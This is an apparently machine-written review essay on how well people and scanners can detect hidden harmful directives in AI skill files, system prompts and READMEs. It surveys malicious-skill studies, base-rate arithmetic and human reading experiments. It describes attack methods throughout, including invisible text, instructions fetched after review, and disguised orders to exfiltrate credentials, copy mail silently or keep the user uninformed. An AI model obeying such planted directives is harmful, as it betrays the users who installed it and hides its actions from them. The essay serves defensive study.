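# Can people find hidden harmful directives in the instructions given to AI systems?

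## What is being audited, and what would count as reliable?

Developers and users steer AI systems largely with ordinary prose. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on a large language model writes a page or more of standing instructions for it. A programmer leaves notes for a coding assistant on how a project works. A stranger publishes a guide to filling in PDF forms, and thousands of people install it. The model acts on all this text, so anyone who can write or alter the text can turn the system against the people who rely on it. The usual advice is that a person should read the text first. A hidden harmful directive is an instruction that works against the people who rely on the system and is worded to escape that reader's notice.

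Instruction text comes in several common kinds. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator places before a user's conversation with a model. *Project notes* are files in a code repository with instructions for a coding assistant on how to build, test and style the software. *Shared prompts* are passages that people copy from a colleague, a forum or an online library and paste into a chat. A *skill file* describes how to do a kind of task, often comes with scripts, and is made for strangers to install. Most of the published evidence comes from skill files, because researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of them from public marketplaces.

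### How the text reaches an agent, and what the agent can then do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and ordinary software carries them out. A system prompt normally enters the model's context (the text it works from) at the start of a session, as project notes usually do, and a shared prompt enters when the user pastes it. Skills arrive in stages. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation from the AI company that created the format, describes three:

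1. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) apiece.
2. When a request matches a description, the agent reads the main file, SKILL.md, which usually runs to fewer than 5,000 tokens.
3. If that file refers to others, the agent opens them as the task requires. It runs any bundled scripts and gets back only their output.

The staging saves space in the context, but it makes an auditor's job larger than it looks. The auditor has to review a whole folder, which has no practical size limit and contains parts that are used only on certain tasks. The model may also run a script without loading its code into the context, so an auditor who skips the scripts can't assume the model has read them.

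Once loaded, a skill has the same access as the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, while skills that run through Anthropic's programming interface get a closed environment with no network access. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, a skill can access the command line, the user's files, stored passwords and keys, and a memory that lasts between sessions, and it can send email and chat messages, according to the security company Snyk (2026).

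*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that installing a skill lets it direct the agent but gives it no privilege that the session lacked before. The study profiled 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach credentials. Very little of this is visible at installation. The format has a field where an author can list tools, but in at least one major agent, listing a tool only turns off its confirmation prompts and leaves every other tool available. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers used the field, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do, so checking the field is no substitute for reading the skill's contents.

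### Who does the reading

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the standard advice, which is to install skills from trusted sources and, if a skill comes from anywhere else, to "thoroughly audit it before use". The people who receive this advice are in very different positions.

A user installing a skill looks at that one skill while a task is waiting, and may know little about the commands it contains. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, expect that users will rarely audit skills in depth. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. A project maintainer, who approves changes to shared code and its notes, is better placed to audit because the change may be a few lines long and the maintainer knows what the project is for.

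A marketplace moderator has the opposite problem, since daily uploads of new skills rose from under 50 to over 500 within a few weeks in early 2026, by Snyk's count. At that time, anyone with a text file and a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub could publish on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. ClawHub has since begun screening skills before listing them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which three scanners examine each skill, then a language model weighs their reports and issues a verdict.

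A professional auditor has the most time and the most explicit instructions. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* asks the auditor to read every file in the skill's folder, run the scripts in isolation, list each command the skill calls for, and look for instructions that change the agent's behaviour on particular inputs. It also says that authors should not review their own skills, and that automated scanning supplements the checklist without replacing it. Neither this guide nor the shorter advice to users says how often auditors find what they are looking for.

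### An instruction is not evidence

Most earlier work on malicious text in AI systems dealt with prompt injection, in which text from an outside party causes a model to follow that party's instructions. In the familiar case, the text is inside data, such as an email. Any command to the reader's AI assistant is suspicious there, because the assistant should not take commands from emails. Many defences therefore separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

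The method fails on a skill file because the whole file consists of instructions. Schmotz and colleagues built a benchmark around this difficulty. Besides 30 injections that no agent should ever follow, they wrote 41 that are harmful in some settings and legitimate in others. One kind directs the agent to copy each document it edits to a server. The agent should comply if the firm has approved the server for backups, but complying would leak the document if the firm forbids transfers to unapproved destinations. The researchers therefore paired each of the 41 with two security policies, one that authorises the action and one that prohibits it. A person who has only the file can't tell which response is correct, however carefully they read it.

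The reader has to judge whether what a skill does fits its stated purpose. Anthropic tells reviewers to look for "operations that don't match the Skill's stated purpose", and Koc and colleagues say trust depends on how the declared purpose, the authority the skill asks for and the setting in which the agent works fit together. This test is sensible, but the attacker also writes the statement of purpose. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) found malicious skills on live marketplaces, including one that presented itself as a secure backup for credentials and uploaded the user's private keys. Access to keys fits that stated purpose, so the reader also has to ask whether a user who understood where the keys were going would still agree to the upload.

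Information from outside a skill's file can often change whether the skill looks harmful. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,887 pairings of a skill with its GitHub project in which both Cisco's open-source scanner and a language model had flagged the skill. When a model compared each skill with the project's documentation and code, only 15 pairings (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign. The results show how much suspicion comes from seeing a skill without its project, but 0.52% is a poor estimate of how many skills were harmful, because the manual check was small, the sample excluded ClawHub, and an attacker can disguise a project as easily as a skill.

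Even experts who can read the whole skill disagree about whether it is malicious. Two of the researchers on the Etteib study, with three and five years of security experience, independently reviewed 359 skills that their detector had flagged. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were offensive security tools that do not attack their own user, and 27 were false alarms. They still disagreed about the other 121, a third of the total. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 157 skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious and could confirm only 95. It classified skills by whether the author meant to compromise the user and whether the behaviour could cause damage. A skill with honest intent but dangerous behaviour counted as "risky", and one whose intent nobody could establish counted as "suspicious".

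These disagreements limit what any test of readers can show. Scoring readers requires an answer key, and competent people don't agree on one for a good share of real skills. Experiments avoid this problem by planting directives known to be harmful, but this leaves out the ambiguous cases.

### Scoring a reader

A reader must pass or flag each file. If we know which files are harmful, we can measure the reader's performance with two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of harmful files the reader flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless files the reader flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a reader could get a perfect hit rate by flagging every file or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging none.

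The *base rate* is the share of the files under review that are harmful. It is a property of the set of files, and it is why accuracy alone misleads. If 1% of files are harmful, a reader who approves every file without opening it is right 99% of the time. A careful reader who catches 90% of the harmful files and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones has a lower accuracy, about 95%.

Suppose that this careful reader goes through 10,000 files, 100 of them harmful. The reader flags 90 of the harmful files and misses 10. Of the 9,900 harmless files, the reader flags 5%, which is 495. That makes 585 flags, of which 90 are right, or about 15%. Now let harmful files be ten times rarer, 100 in 100,000. The reader still catches 90, but the false alarms grow to 4,995, and fewer than 2% of the flags are right. In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

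$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

The reader's skill has not changed between the two cases. The same arithmetic gives the chance that a file is harmful even though the reader passed it:

| Share of files that are harmful | Flags that are right | Harmful files among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1 in 10 |
| 1.9% | 26% | 1 in 490 |
| 1% | 15% | 1 in 940 |
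| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |

A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% may sound arbitrary, but the best current software performs at about that level. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, and the best overall missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. Their test set held 886 malicious skills and 591 benign ones. In a pile like that, about 96% of such a detector's flags would be right. At a base rate of 1% the figure would be 13%, and at 0.1% it would be 1.5%. Test sets in this field are commonly full of malicious files: Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, used nearly equal numbers of malicious and benign skills. That is a reasonable way to measure hits and false alarms, and a hopeless guide to how much a flag is worth on a real marketplace. (Rarity also affects how attentively people look, a separate problem that the arithmetic leaves out.)

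A more suspicious reader can catch more harmful files, but at the risk of flagging more harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which pooled 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, found this trade-off across automated detectors. Those that caught most malicious skills also flagged many unfamiliar harmless ones, while those with fewer false alarms missed far more malicious skills. To compare readers regardless of how readily they flag files, researchers ask them to rate how suspicious each file is and compute the *AUROC*, the chance that a random harmful file gets a higher rating than a random harmless one. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When Etteib and colleagues tested their skills with a detector designed to find injections inside data, it scored 0.564, only slightly better than guessing.

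A reader with a high AUROC can still perform poorly when harmful files are rare. Assume that suspicion ratings for harmful and harmless files follow two bell curves of equal width. The careful reader in the example then has an AUROC of about 0.98, which would count as excellent in most fields. If that reader becomes strict enough to flag only one harmless file in 1,000, the hit rate drops from 90% to about 43%. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 30% of the flags would then be right, up from 2%, but the reader would miss more than half of the harmful files. An equally strict reader with an AUROC of 0.9 would catch only about 10% of them.

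### How rare harmful files are

Published counts give a rough range for the base rate of malicious skills. At the high end, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, confirmed 76 among the 3,984 that Snyk analysed in February 2026 (1.9%). The true number was higher, because the team didn't have time to review everything its scanners had flagged. At the low end, Etteib and colleagues confirmed 131 among 134,934 (just under 0.1%).

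This second figure is a lower bound, probably well below the true one. The researchers set their detector to minimise false alarms, and at that setting it had caught 11 of 21 malicious skills in laboratory tests. The 131 also excludes the 121 disputed cases. Other counts fall in between. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills in a collection of about 150,000 (0.27%), and ClawHub's automated review flagged 206 of 67,453 as malicious (0.31%).

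The worked example's rates of 1% and 0.1% are therefore realistic, with two reservations. First, the rate on a given marketplace can jump within days because harmful skills come in batches. Snyk's team traced more than 40 that followed one pattern to a single party. Second, hidden harmful directives are rarer than harmful skills overall, because many harmful skills make no effort to hide. Of the 131 that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 82 disguised their intent and 49 showed it openly, some of them in the title.

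A deeper problem is that all these counts start from what a scanner or an automated review flagged, so they leave out any directive that neither software nor people recognise. Pandey and colleagues made one of the few attempts to check the unflagged remainder. Reviewers read in full 140 skills chosen at random from the 5,971 that the automated analysis had labelled benign, and found no missed threats. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.1%, or about 125 of the skills labelled benign, compared with the 338 labelled malicious or suspicious. The check also assumes that reviewers would recognise a well-disguised directive when they read it, which is uncertain.

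### Reliable for one user, and for a marketplace

For someone choosing a single skill, a false alarm does little harm, because the user can usually find another skill that does the same job or do without. The chance that a skill which passed review is harmful matters more, and it depends almost entirely on the hit rate. If a user installs 20 skills over a year from a source where 1% are harmful, and the skills are independent, the chance of installing at least one harmful skill is about 18% without review. A reader with a 50% hit rate lowers that chance to 10%, and one with a 90% hit rate lowers it to 2%. Such a user could tolerate wrongly rejecting one harmless skill in five. "Reliable" here should mean a high hit rate against *disguised* directives, achieved with the time and knowledge the user has.

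Disguise matters here because an overall detection rate can hide a much lower rate on disguised directives. When Etteib and colleagues had a language model judge each skill in full, it caught 44 of the 49 openly malicious skills (90%) but only 37 of the 82 disguised ones (45%). A person's detection rates could differ in the same way, and a test that reports only a combined rate would not show it.

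A marketplace needs a high hit rate even more, because a miss affects everyone who installs the skill. But it also needs a low false-alarm rate. In the example with 100,000 files, moderators would have to recheck 5,085 flagged skills to find the 90 that deserve removal. At ten minutes each, that would take almost 850 hours, and honest authors would have to wait for the review. With a base rate of 0.1% and the hit rate still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one harmless file in 1,000 for even half of the flags to be right.

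Deployed scanners fall far short of this. Yang and colleagues found that one scanner on ClawHub advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it analysed. If 1% of skills were harmful and the scanner caught every one, only about 2% of its warnings would be correct, and a user who ignored them all would seldom install a harmful skill. For a marketplace, then, "reliable" has to cover the whole process that follows a flag: how many harmful skills it removes, how many harmless ones it blocks, and whether the moderators can keep up with the uploads.

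## What can be hidden from a careful reader?

Reviewers can only catch what the text in front of them gives away. Imagine one who reads every word of a skill file and understands each command in it. A harmful directive can still get past this person in four ways:

- *Invisible text*: the model receives characters that the reviewer's screen doesn't show.
- *Outside content*: the directive sits on a linked web page, in another file, or in a version that the author publishes after the review.
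- *Disguised directives*: the words are in plain view but look like a normal part of the task.
- *Wording with unforeseen effects*: a sentence changes the model's behaviour in a way that nobody can predict by reading it.

More careful reading helps a good deal with disguised directives but much less with other kinds, so the detection rate for one kind is a poor guide to the rate for another. Attackers are trying to get past reviewers. VirusTotal, a company that checks files for malware, discusses the practice in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which follows its analysis of 35,878 skills.

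### Invisible text

A PDF or web page is stored as characters and displayed as a picture. A language model usually works from the characters, while a person sees the picture, and an author can make the two differ. The best-known way is to set words in the same colour as the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists nine kinds of concealment and gives examples from real documents. Some job applicants' CVs contained hidden orders to recommend them, and some researchers' papers contained hidden requests for a favourable review. Concealment is reason enough to investigate, but it doesn't prove bad intent. One preprint contained a hidden line that would make an AI system put a telltale phrase in its review, so that the paper's authors could catch reviewers who had used AI.

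PhantomLint, Murray's detector, finds hidden text by comparing the two versions of the document:

1. It takes a block of stored text and checks whether any of it resembles an instruction to an AI system. By default it compares the meaning of the text with ten sample phrases.
2. If something matches, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and makes an image of that area.
3. Character-recognition software reads the image, which gives the words that a person could see.
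4. The program removes those words from the stored text. If any of the suspicious words remain, they are hidden.

This procedure doesn't depend on how the author hid the text, so it can work on tricks its designer never thought of. Murray made 26 test documents covering all nine kinds of concealment, and the program found the hidden instruction in every one. But a perfect score on only 26 documents is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 11%, and Murray wrote both the program and the test. The false-alarm rate was about 0.092%. If 1% of documents contained hidden instructions and the program caught 90% of them, about 91% of its flags would be right, compared with 15% for the careful human reader in the earlier example, which used the same base rate and hit rate.

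Step 1 is the weak point because hidden text doesn't have to sound like an instruction. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,682 real resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company where one of the researchers works. The researchers built two detectors. The first uses rules to find text that is too small or too faint to see, then asks a language model whether the concealment looks deliberate. The second shows an image-reading model the page as displayed, along with the extracted text, and asks which text is missing from the display.

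About 1% of the resumes, or roughly 2,000, contained hidden injections. More than 90% of the injections were lists of skills or invented experience with no explicit instruction, meant to influence the software that matches applicants to jobs. The share of resumes with injections spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number kept rising because more people were applying. The 1% is an estimate because the researchers could check their detectors by hand only on a small sample.

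A detector that looks only for hidden commands would therefore have missed most of what these applicants hid. It could also miss harmful text hidden in instructions, since a concealed false statement that an employer has approved some server for backups could do as much damage as an order to send files there. In a skill file, nearly everything resembles an instruction to an AI system, so PhantomLint's step 1 would rule out very little. It makes more sense to report every difference between the stored and displayed text, and let a person or a model decide which are accidents of formatting.

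Skill files, project notes and system prompts are usually plain text, which makes it easier to compare what a reader sees with what the file contains. Two things can still be hidden: comments that a website leaves out when it formats the page, and invisible characters. Opening the raw file reveals the comments, and a few lines of code can list the characters, which nobody could find by eye. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as in emoji and Persian spelling, so someone still has to review the list.

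### Outside content

A skill that was harmless when reviewed can still do harm when an agent uses it, because the agent may load text that the reviewer never had. Linked files are the simplest case. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (February 2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills for the OpenClaw assistant. Many contained no malicious code and instead directed the agent to download and run files from elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. A reader can see such a link and be suspicious of it, but can't know what it will lead to next week. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill that had the agent collect new instructions every four hours, which let the skill's author change those instructions after a reviewer had approved it.

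In June 2026, the security firm AIR released a harmless test skill that passed every scanner the firm tried and, by AIR's own count, reached about 26,000 agents (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill pointed agents to an outside web page that its author could rewrite at any time after the scan (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found that almost all of the text in that file was what a competent, honest author would write about a new piece of software. The one thing wrong was the web address of the documentation, which didn't belong to the company that makes the software. A reviewer could have caught this by looking up the company's real address. Reading the skill more slowly would not have helped, because a reader who doesn't know the right address can't see that this one is wrong.

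Harmful text can also sit in a file that the reviewer has no reason to open. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case that the company Forever Security reported in October 2026. The company found a file of project notes in a customer's Downloads folder that contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't establish how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A programmer who had read every file in a project would still have been exposed if they started the agent in the wrong folder.

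Third, the author may change the skill after the review. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports that the security firm Zenity Labs found attackers who had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though download counts are easy to inflate and not every download means a victim. The security company ESET, which has scanned more than 60,000 skills, gives the example of a skill that rates video quality and needs the user's access key for an online service. Its author could later change it to send the key elsewhere. The version the reviewer approved might have been harmless, with nothing hidden in it to find.

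Updates are common enough for this to matter. ESET counts 72% of the skills it scans as new and the rest as updates of existing ones. A moderator who read each skill only when it first appeared would miss more than a quarter of the incoming versions.

Much of this can be fixed without better readers. Software can record a digital fingerprint of the approved files and refuse to load anything that doesn't match, and an agent can use a saved copy of a linked page instead of the live one. Both measures make sure that the reviewer and the agent get the same text, without which the review has little value, but neither shows whether that text is harmful.

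### Disguised directives

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of how malicious skills present themselves. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and used pattern-matching rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Two reviewers independently examined the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of those collected.

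The team ran the skills and compared what each one did with what its public description would lead a user to expect. In 115 of the 157 skills (73%), both reviewers found at least one capability that a user could not have inferred. Of these hidden capabilities, 47% were connections to undisclosed servers, 18% were behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, and 11% were deliberately unreadable code.

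Most of the evidence was nevertheless in the prose. The researchers labelled 632 malicious features in the 157 skills, and 532 of them (84%) were in the main instruction file, compared with 8.5% in executable code. Only 16 of the 632 depended on comments or invisible characters. A person who read the main file in full would therefore usually have seen something malicious, though they might not have recognised it.

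The skills showed few signs of harm at first glance. A calculator opened a connection through which a stranger could control the user's computer, and a slide-making tool did much the same. A skill presented as a way to enforce truthfulness, which appealed to people who worry about safety, contained five attempts to override the agent's other instructions. The length of the main file was no guide either, since it had practically no correlation with the number of malicious features.

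One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, each imitating a different brand, across 15 business sectors. All 85 contained the same 26 lines, which included assurances that the user's credentials would stay private. The installation step, however, downloaded and ran code from the attacker's server. A user reading a single skill would have seen only the assurances, but a moderator comparing several could have spotted the repetition.

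This publisher's dominance also distorts the survey's percentages. For example, 118 of the 157 skills (75%) downloaded and ran outside code. Without the 85 imitations, the figure would be just under half.

Some skills contained explicit orders to keep the user uninformed. Liu and colleagues counted 20 instructions to keep something secret and four to operate silently. An email skill directed the agent to copy outgoing messages to the attacker without asking or telling the user. Another skill, for the workplace chat service Slack, prohibited the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. These lines are among the easiest harmful directives to judge, if the reader reaches them, because an honest email assistant has no reason to conceal who receives the mail.

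Milder instructions to keep quiet are much harder to recognize as harmful. AIR's test skill encouraged the agent to handle installation without troubling the user over technical details. Hoppe considers this normal guidance, and many users would welcome it. An instruction to keep quiet about a theft may use nearly the same words as one about a routine step, so the reader has to work out what the agent would be keeping from the user.

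A disguised directive can also be very short. One skill in the survey was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines to a file of 484, telling the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server. A backup step looks sensible on its own. Only a reviewer who knew that an original existed could have used a program to compare the two versions, isolate the three lines, and then focus on finding out where the backups went.

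Disguise works because honest skills do many of the same things as malicious ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, including careless but well-meaning ones. Risky behaviour is so common that it can't by itself prove malice. The reader has to compare a skill's behaviour with its stated purpose, the same comparison Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use to define a deceptive instruction. This easily exposes the calculator with the remote connection, but not the false credential backup that Etteib and colleagues found.

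The count of 157 has some support but is open to doubt. The two reviewers in the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues agreed on 94.5% of cases, and the registries eventually removed or delisted every skill that the team reported. The removals are weaker evidence than they seem, because a registry loses almost nothing by dropping a skill that security researchers have complained about. Yang and colleagues also re-examined a set of 157 and could confirm only 95. The examples of disguise are more reliable than the total because they rest on what particular skills contained and did, though they include only disguises that were detected.

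### Wording with unforeseen effects

A reader with enough knowledge could work out the meaning of a disguised directive. But with some wording, even that reader couldn't identify the harm from the text alone, because it depends on how a particular model responds. Two incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, show the difference.

In May 2025 Grok made repeated claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, which Neowin (2025) reproduced in part, that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the statement, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (IT-Online). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change got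 around xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI never said who it was. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

On this account, the May change was an explicit order, and a reviewer who saw it would very probably have objected. The system failed because no reviewer saw it in time. Tighter control over who can edit the prompt might have prevented the incident, but better reading would have made no difference.

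In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic and other racist replies, and xAI reversed changes to its prompt (The Decoder, 2025). xAI said that month that a software update had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. It blamed lines that told Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about causing offence, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said these lines had led Grok to echo extremist posts when it should have declined to go along with them.

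None of these lines mentions race or extremism. A wary reviewer might have questioned the one about offence, but any company might tell its chatbot on a social network to match a post's tone. The lines caused harm in combination, on a site where some of the posts were extremist. Even afterwards, xAI's staff could not identify the responsible lines by reading them. They had to remove and vary parts of the instructions and see how the replies changed.

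Both accounts come from the company responsible, which had obvious reasons to blame a rogue editor in May and outdated code in July. If its July account is true, nobody wrote those lines to do harm, so they were not a hidden harmful directive. They still show that a few ordinary sentences can have a serious effect that readers don't foresee. Someone could deliberately search for such sentences, and researchers have already shifted a model's recommendations just by replacing words in a prompt with near-synonyms.

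An attacker who does this can try hundreds of phrasings on the model and keep one that works, while a reviewer who only reads the prompt has to guess what a single innocent-looking sentence does. xAI's promise to publish its prompts helps against an inserted order like the one in May, because outsiders can spot it. To catch lines like those in July, outsiders would have to test the prompt as well as read it.

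### Which problems call for what

The four classes need different kinds of work:

| Class | Kind of problem | What careful reading can do | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text | Display | Nothing | A program that compares stored and displayed text |
| Outside content | Access, then judgement | Show that the file depends on something else | Fixed copies of everything the agent will load |
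| Disguised directives | Judgement | Find them, if the reader judges well | Knowledge of the task, the destinations and any original version |
| Wording with unforeseen effects | Model behaviour | Raise a suspicion at best | Trials of the model with and without the wording |

One skill can belong to several classes. AIR's test skill combined ordinary-looking guidance with a web page that the skill's author controlled, so a reviewer needed both the judgement to question the address and a fixed copy of the page. A display check that finds nothing is therefore no evidence that the visible words are safe.

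Test runs don't replace reading either. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each skill for 60 seconds at a time with several inputs. They later examined 413 of the suspicious skills that these runs had not confirmed as malicious, and 93% had triggers that had never fired. The runs therefore missed some of what these skills could do, though a dormant trigger doesn't prove malice. A short trial will probably miss behaviour that occurs only at the end of the month, or only when the skill finds a certain kind of file, but a person who reads the condition in the text knows what to test.

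## What happened when people read instructions with something planted in them?

Many people advise reading instruction text before trusting it, but hardly anyone has tested that advice. Two teams have altered such text and asked people to read it. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted harmful steps in software setup guides. Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Whisperer*, changed a few words in short prompts so that a model would mention a chosen brand more often. Neither team told its readers to look for an attack. Several other teams have asked security researchers to pick out malicious skills, but they used real marketplaces, where nobody knows for certain which skills are malicious.

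### Setup guides with a planted leak

Most software projects have a README, a file that introduces the project and explains how to install it. Programmers write READMEs for each other, but coding agents now follow them too. Kao and colleagues collected 500 READMEs from GitHub, 100 for each of five programming languages, and planted an instruction in the setup or requirements section to send a file of private data to an outsider by a typed command, through an online document service or by email. Some versions also included an instruction to delete the evidence. Except in variants that put it behind a link, the planted instruction was disguised but in plain view, and the researchers checked that it suited the style of each file. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, sent the private file in up to 85% of trials.

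The researchers then recruited 15 people aged 23 to 30 at a European university. Six came from computer science, four from electrical engineering, three from management information systems and two from robotics, and all of them had used READMEs before. Each person reviewed three files, for a total of 45 reviews. Nobody identified a planted instruction. In 24 reviews (53.3%) the reader noted nothing abnormal, and in 18 (40%) the reader complained only about grammar or odd wording. In the other three (6.6%) the reader had a vague feeling that something was inappropriate or dangerous but didn't connect it to the planted sentence. As an example of detection, the researchers quote a reader who found it odd that a project invited people to say hello by email. That looks like an ordinary contact line, so this example may have been a false alarm.

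The 0% result measures how often people notice an attack without being told to look for one. The researchers asked for sentences that needed changing "to improve its clarity or completeness" and deliberately didn't mention security, because they expected that any mention of it would inflate the rate. Participants were editing the instructions, not judging whether they were safe.

Kao and colleagues argue that a clarity review resembles the way developers normally read documentation, but this is debatable. Someone about to install a program skims the README for commands, so a clarity reviewer probably reads more of the words. But the person installing is putting a computer at risk, while the participants had nothing to lose, so it isn't obvious which of the two would catch more.

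The 40% is also hard to interpret. The researchers define this category as planted sentences that a reader called unclear or unnatural without thinking of security. If the reviews fit that definition, these readers noticed the planted sentence but mistook it for poor writing, and a simple question about safety might have turned many of these reviews into detections. But the sample comments don't fit the definition very well. One says that the "About" paragraph is too long, and another objects to an unexplained temperature setting. If most of the 18 reviews were like this, those readers never noticed the planted sentence.

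Fifteen people is also a small sample. Suppose that a share *p* of people like these would spot at least one planted instruction while reviewing three files for clarity. The chance that all 15 miss everything is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 15 times. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/15} \approx 0.22$$

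The true detection rate could be as high as about 22%. (The one-sided limit, used earlier for PhantomLint's 26 documents, would be 18%.) Treating the 45 reviews as separate trials gives a limit of about 8% per file, but three reviews by one person aren't independent. A reader who skims one file will probably skim all three. A 22% rate would be poor protection for someone reading alone, but rather good for a popular project with hundreds of readers, provided that one of them reported the problem.

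There is no false-alarm rate to compare with the hit rate. The results also aren't broken down by type of disguise, which matters because the planted instructions varied a lot. An order to email private data and then delete the sent message doesn't belong in an installation guide, and a reader who was thinking about security would hopefully notice that. A shell command with the same effect is harder to recognize because the reader has to know what the command does.

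Kao and colleagues asked six language models from 2024 and 2025 whether a README was safe. GPT-4o and o3 flagged 90% of the files with an instruction planted in the text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged none. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged no clean files. When the instruction was behind a link, the best model flagged 30%. The scores are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each test used very few files, and the models are now old.

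In a separate simulation, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked as agents on the same kind of file. Each tried to carry out the planted instructions in at least 46% of trials. Models that often followed a planted instruction when their job was installation usually flagged one when their job was to judge safety. People may or may not behave the same way, but the humans and GPT-4o were given different tasks, which is a good reason not to conclude from "0% of humans, 90% of GPT-4o" that people are worse at finding planted instructions.

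### Readers with a job to finish

A much larger experiment also suggests that people who are busy with something else notice very little. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with AI agents that the researchers had already compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate from a pile of CVs or asking for a software library suggestion. In the hiring task, a hidden note in one CV skewed the agent's ranking. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

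Each participant got one of three kinds of warning about the risks. Of those who got a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something, compared with 20% of those who got a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants could correctly say what was wrong, although about three quarters had felt confident beforehand that they could spot problems with AI.

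These people were judging an agent's output and mostly never saw the instruction that had corrupted it, so the rates don't apply to someone reading the instruction file. The effect of the warnings may still apply. A general notice did little, partly because only 24% of users noticed it. Interrupting people did more, but three quarters of them still sensed nothing wrong. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the paper reports the three groups as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

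Li and colleagues also report that people with IT or coding expertise did worse than everyone else, which they call the expert's paradox. With the single notice, 6.8% of the experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. Differences of that size in groups this small could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that technical knowledge gave no visible advantage to people who were focused on the task. This fits the README result, where the readers also had technical training.

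### Prompts with nothing to find

Lin and colleagues tested whether a website or service that supplies ready-made prompts could favour a brand without its users noticing. They compiled lists of near-synonyms and had software choose the replacements most likely to make a model mention the brand. At most seven words changed in any prompt, and the request stayed practically the same. None of the altered prompts contained a harmful instruction.

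The human test had 845 participants in the United States, split into 12 groups of about 70. For each of six products or services, one group saw the original prompt and another saw the altered one. Participants had at least ten seconds to look at the prompt. They then said how clear it was, how likely they were to use it, whether it was biased towards a brand, and whether anything stood out. After that, they read a model's answer and rated it in a similar way.

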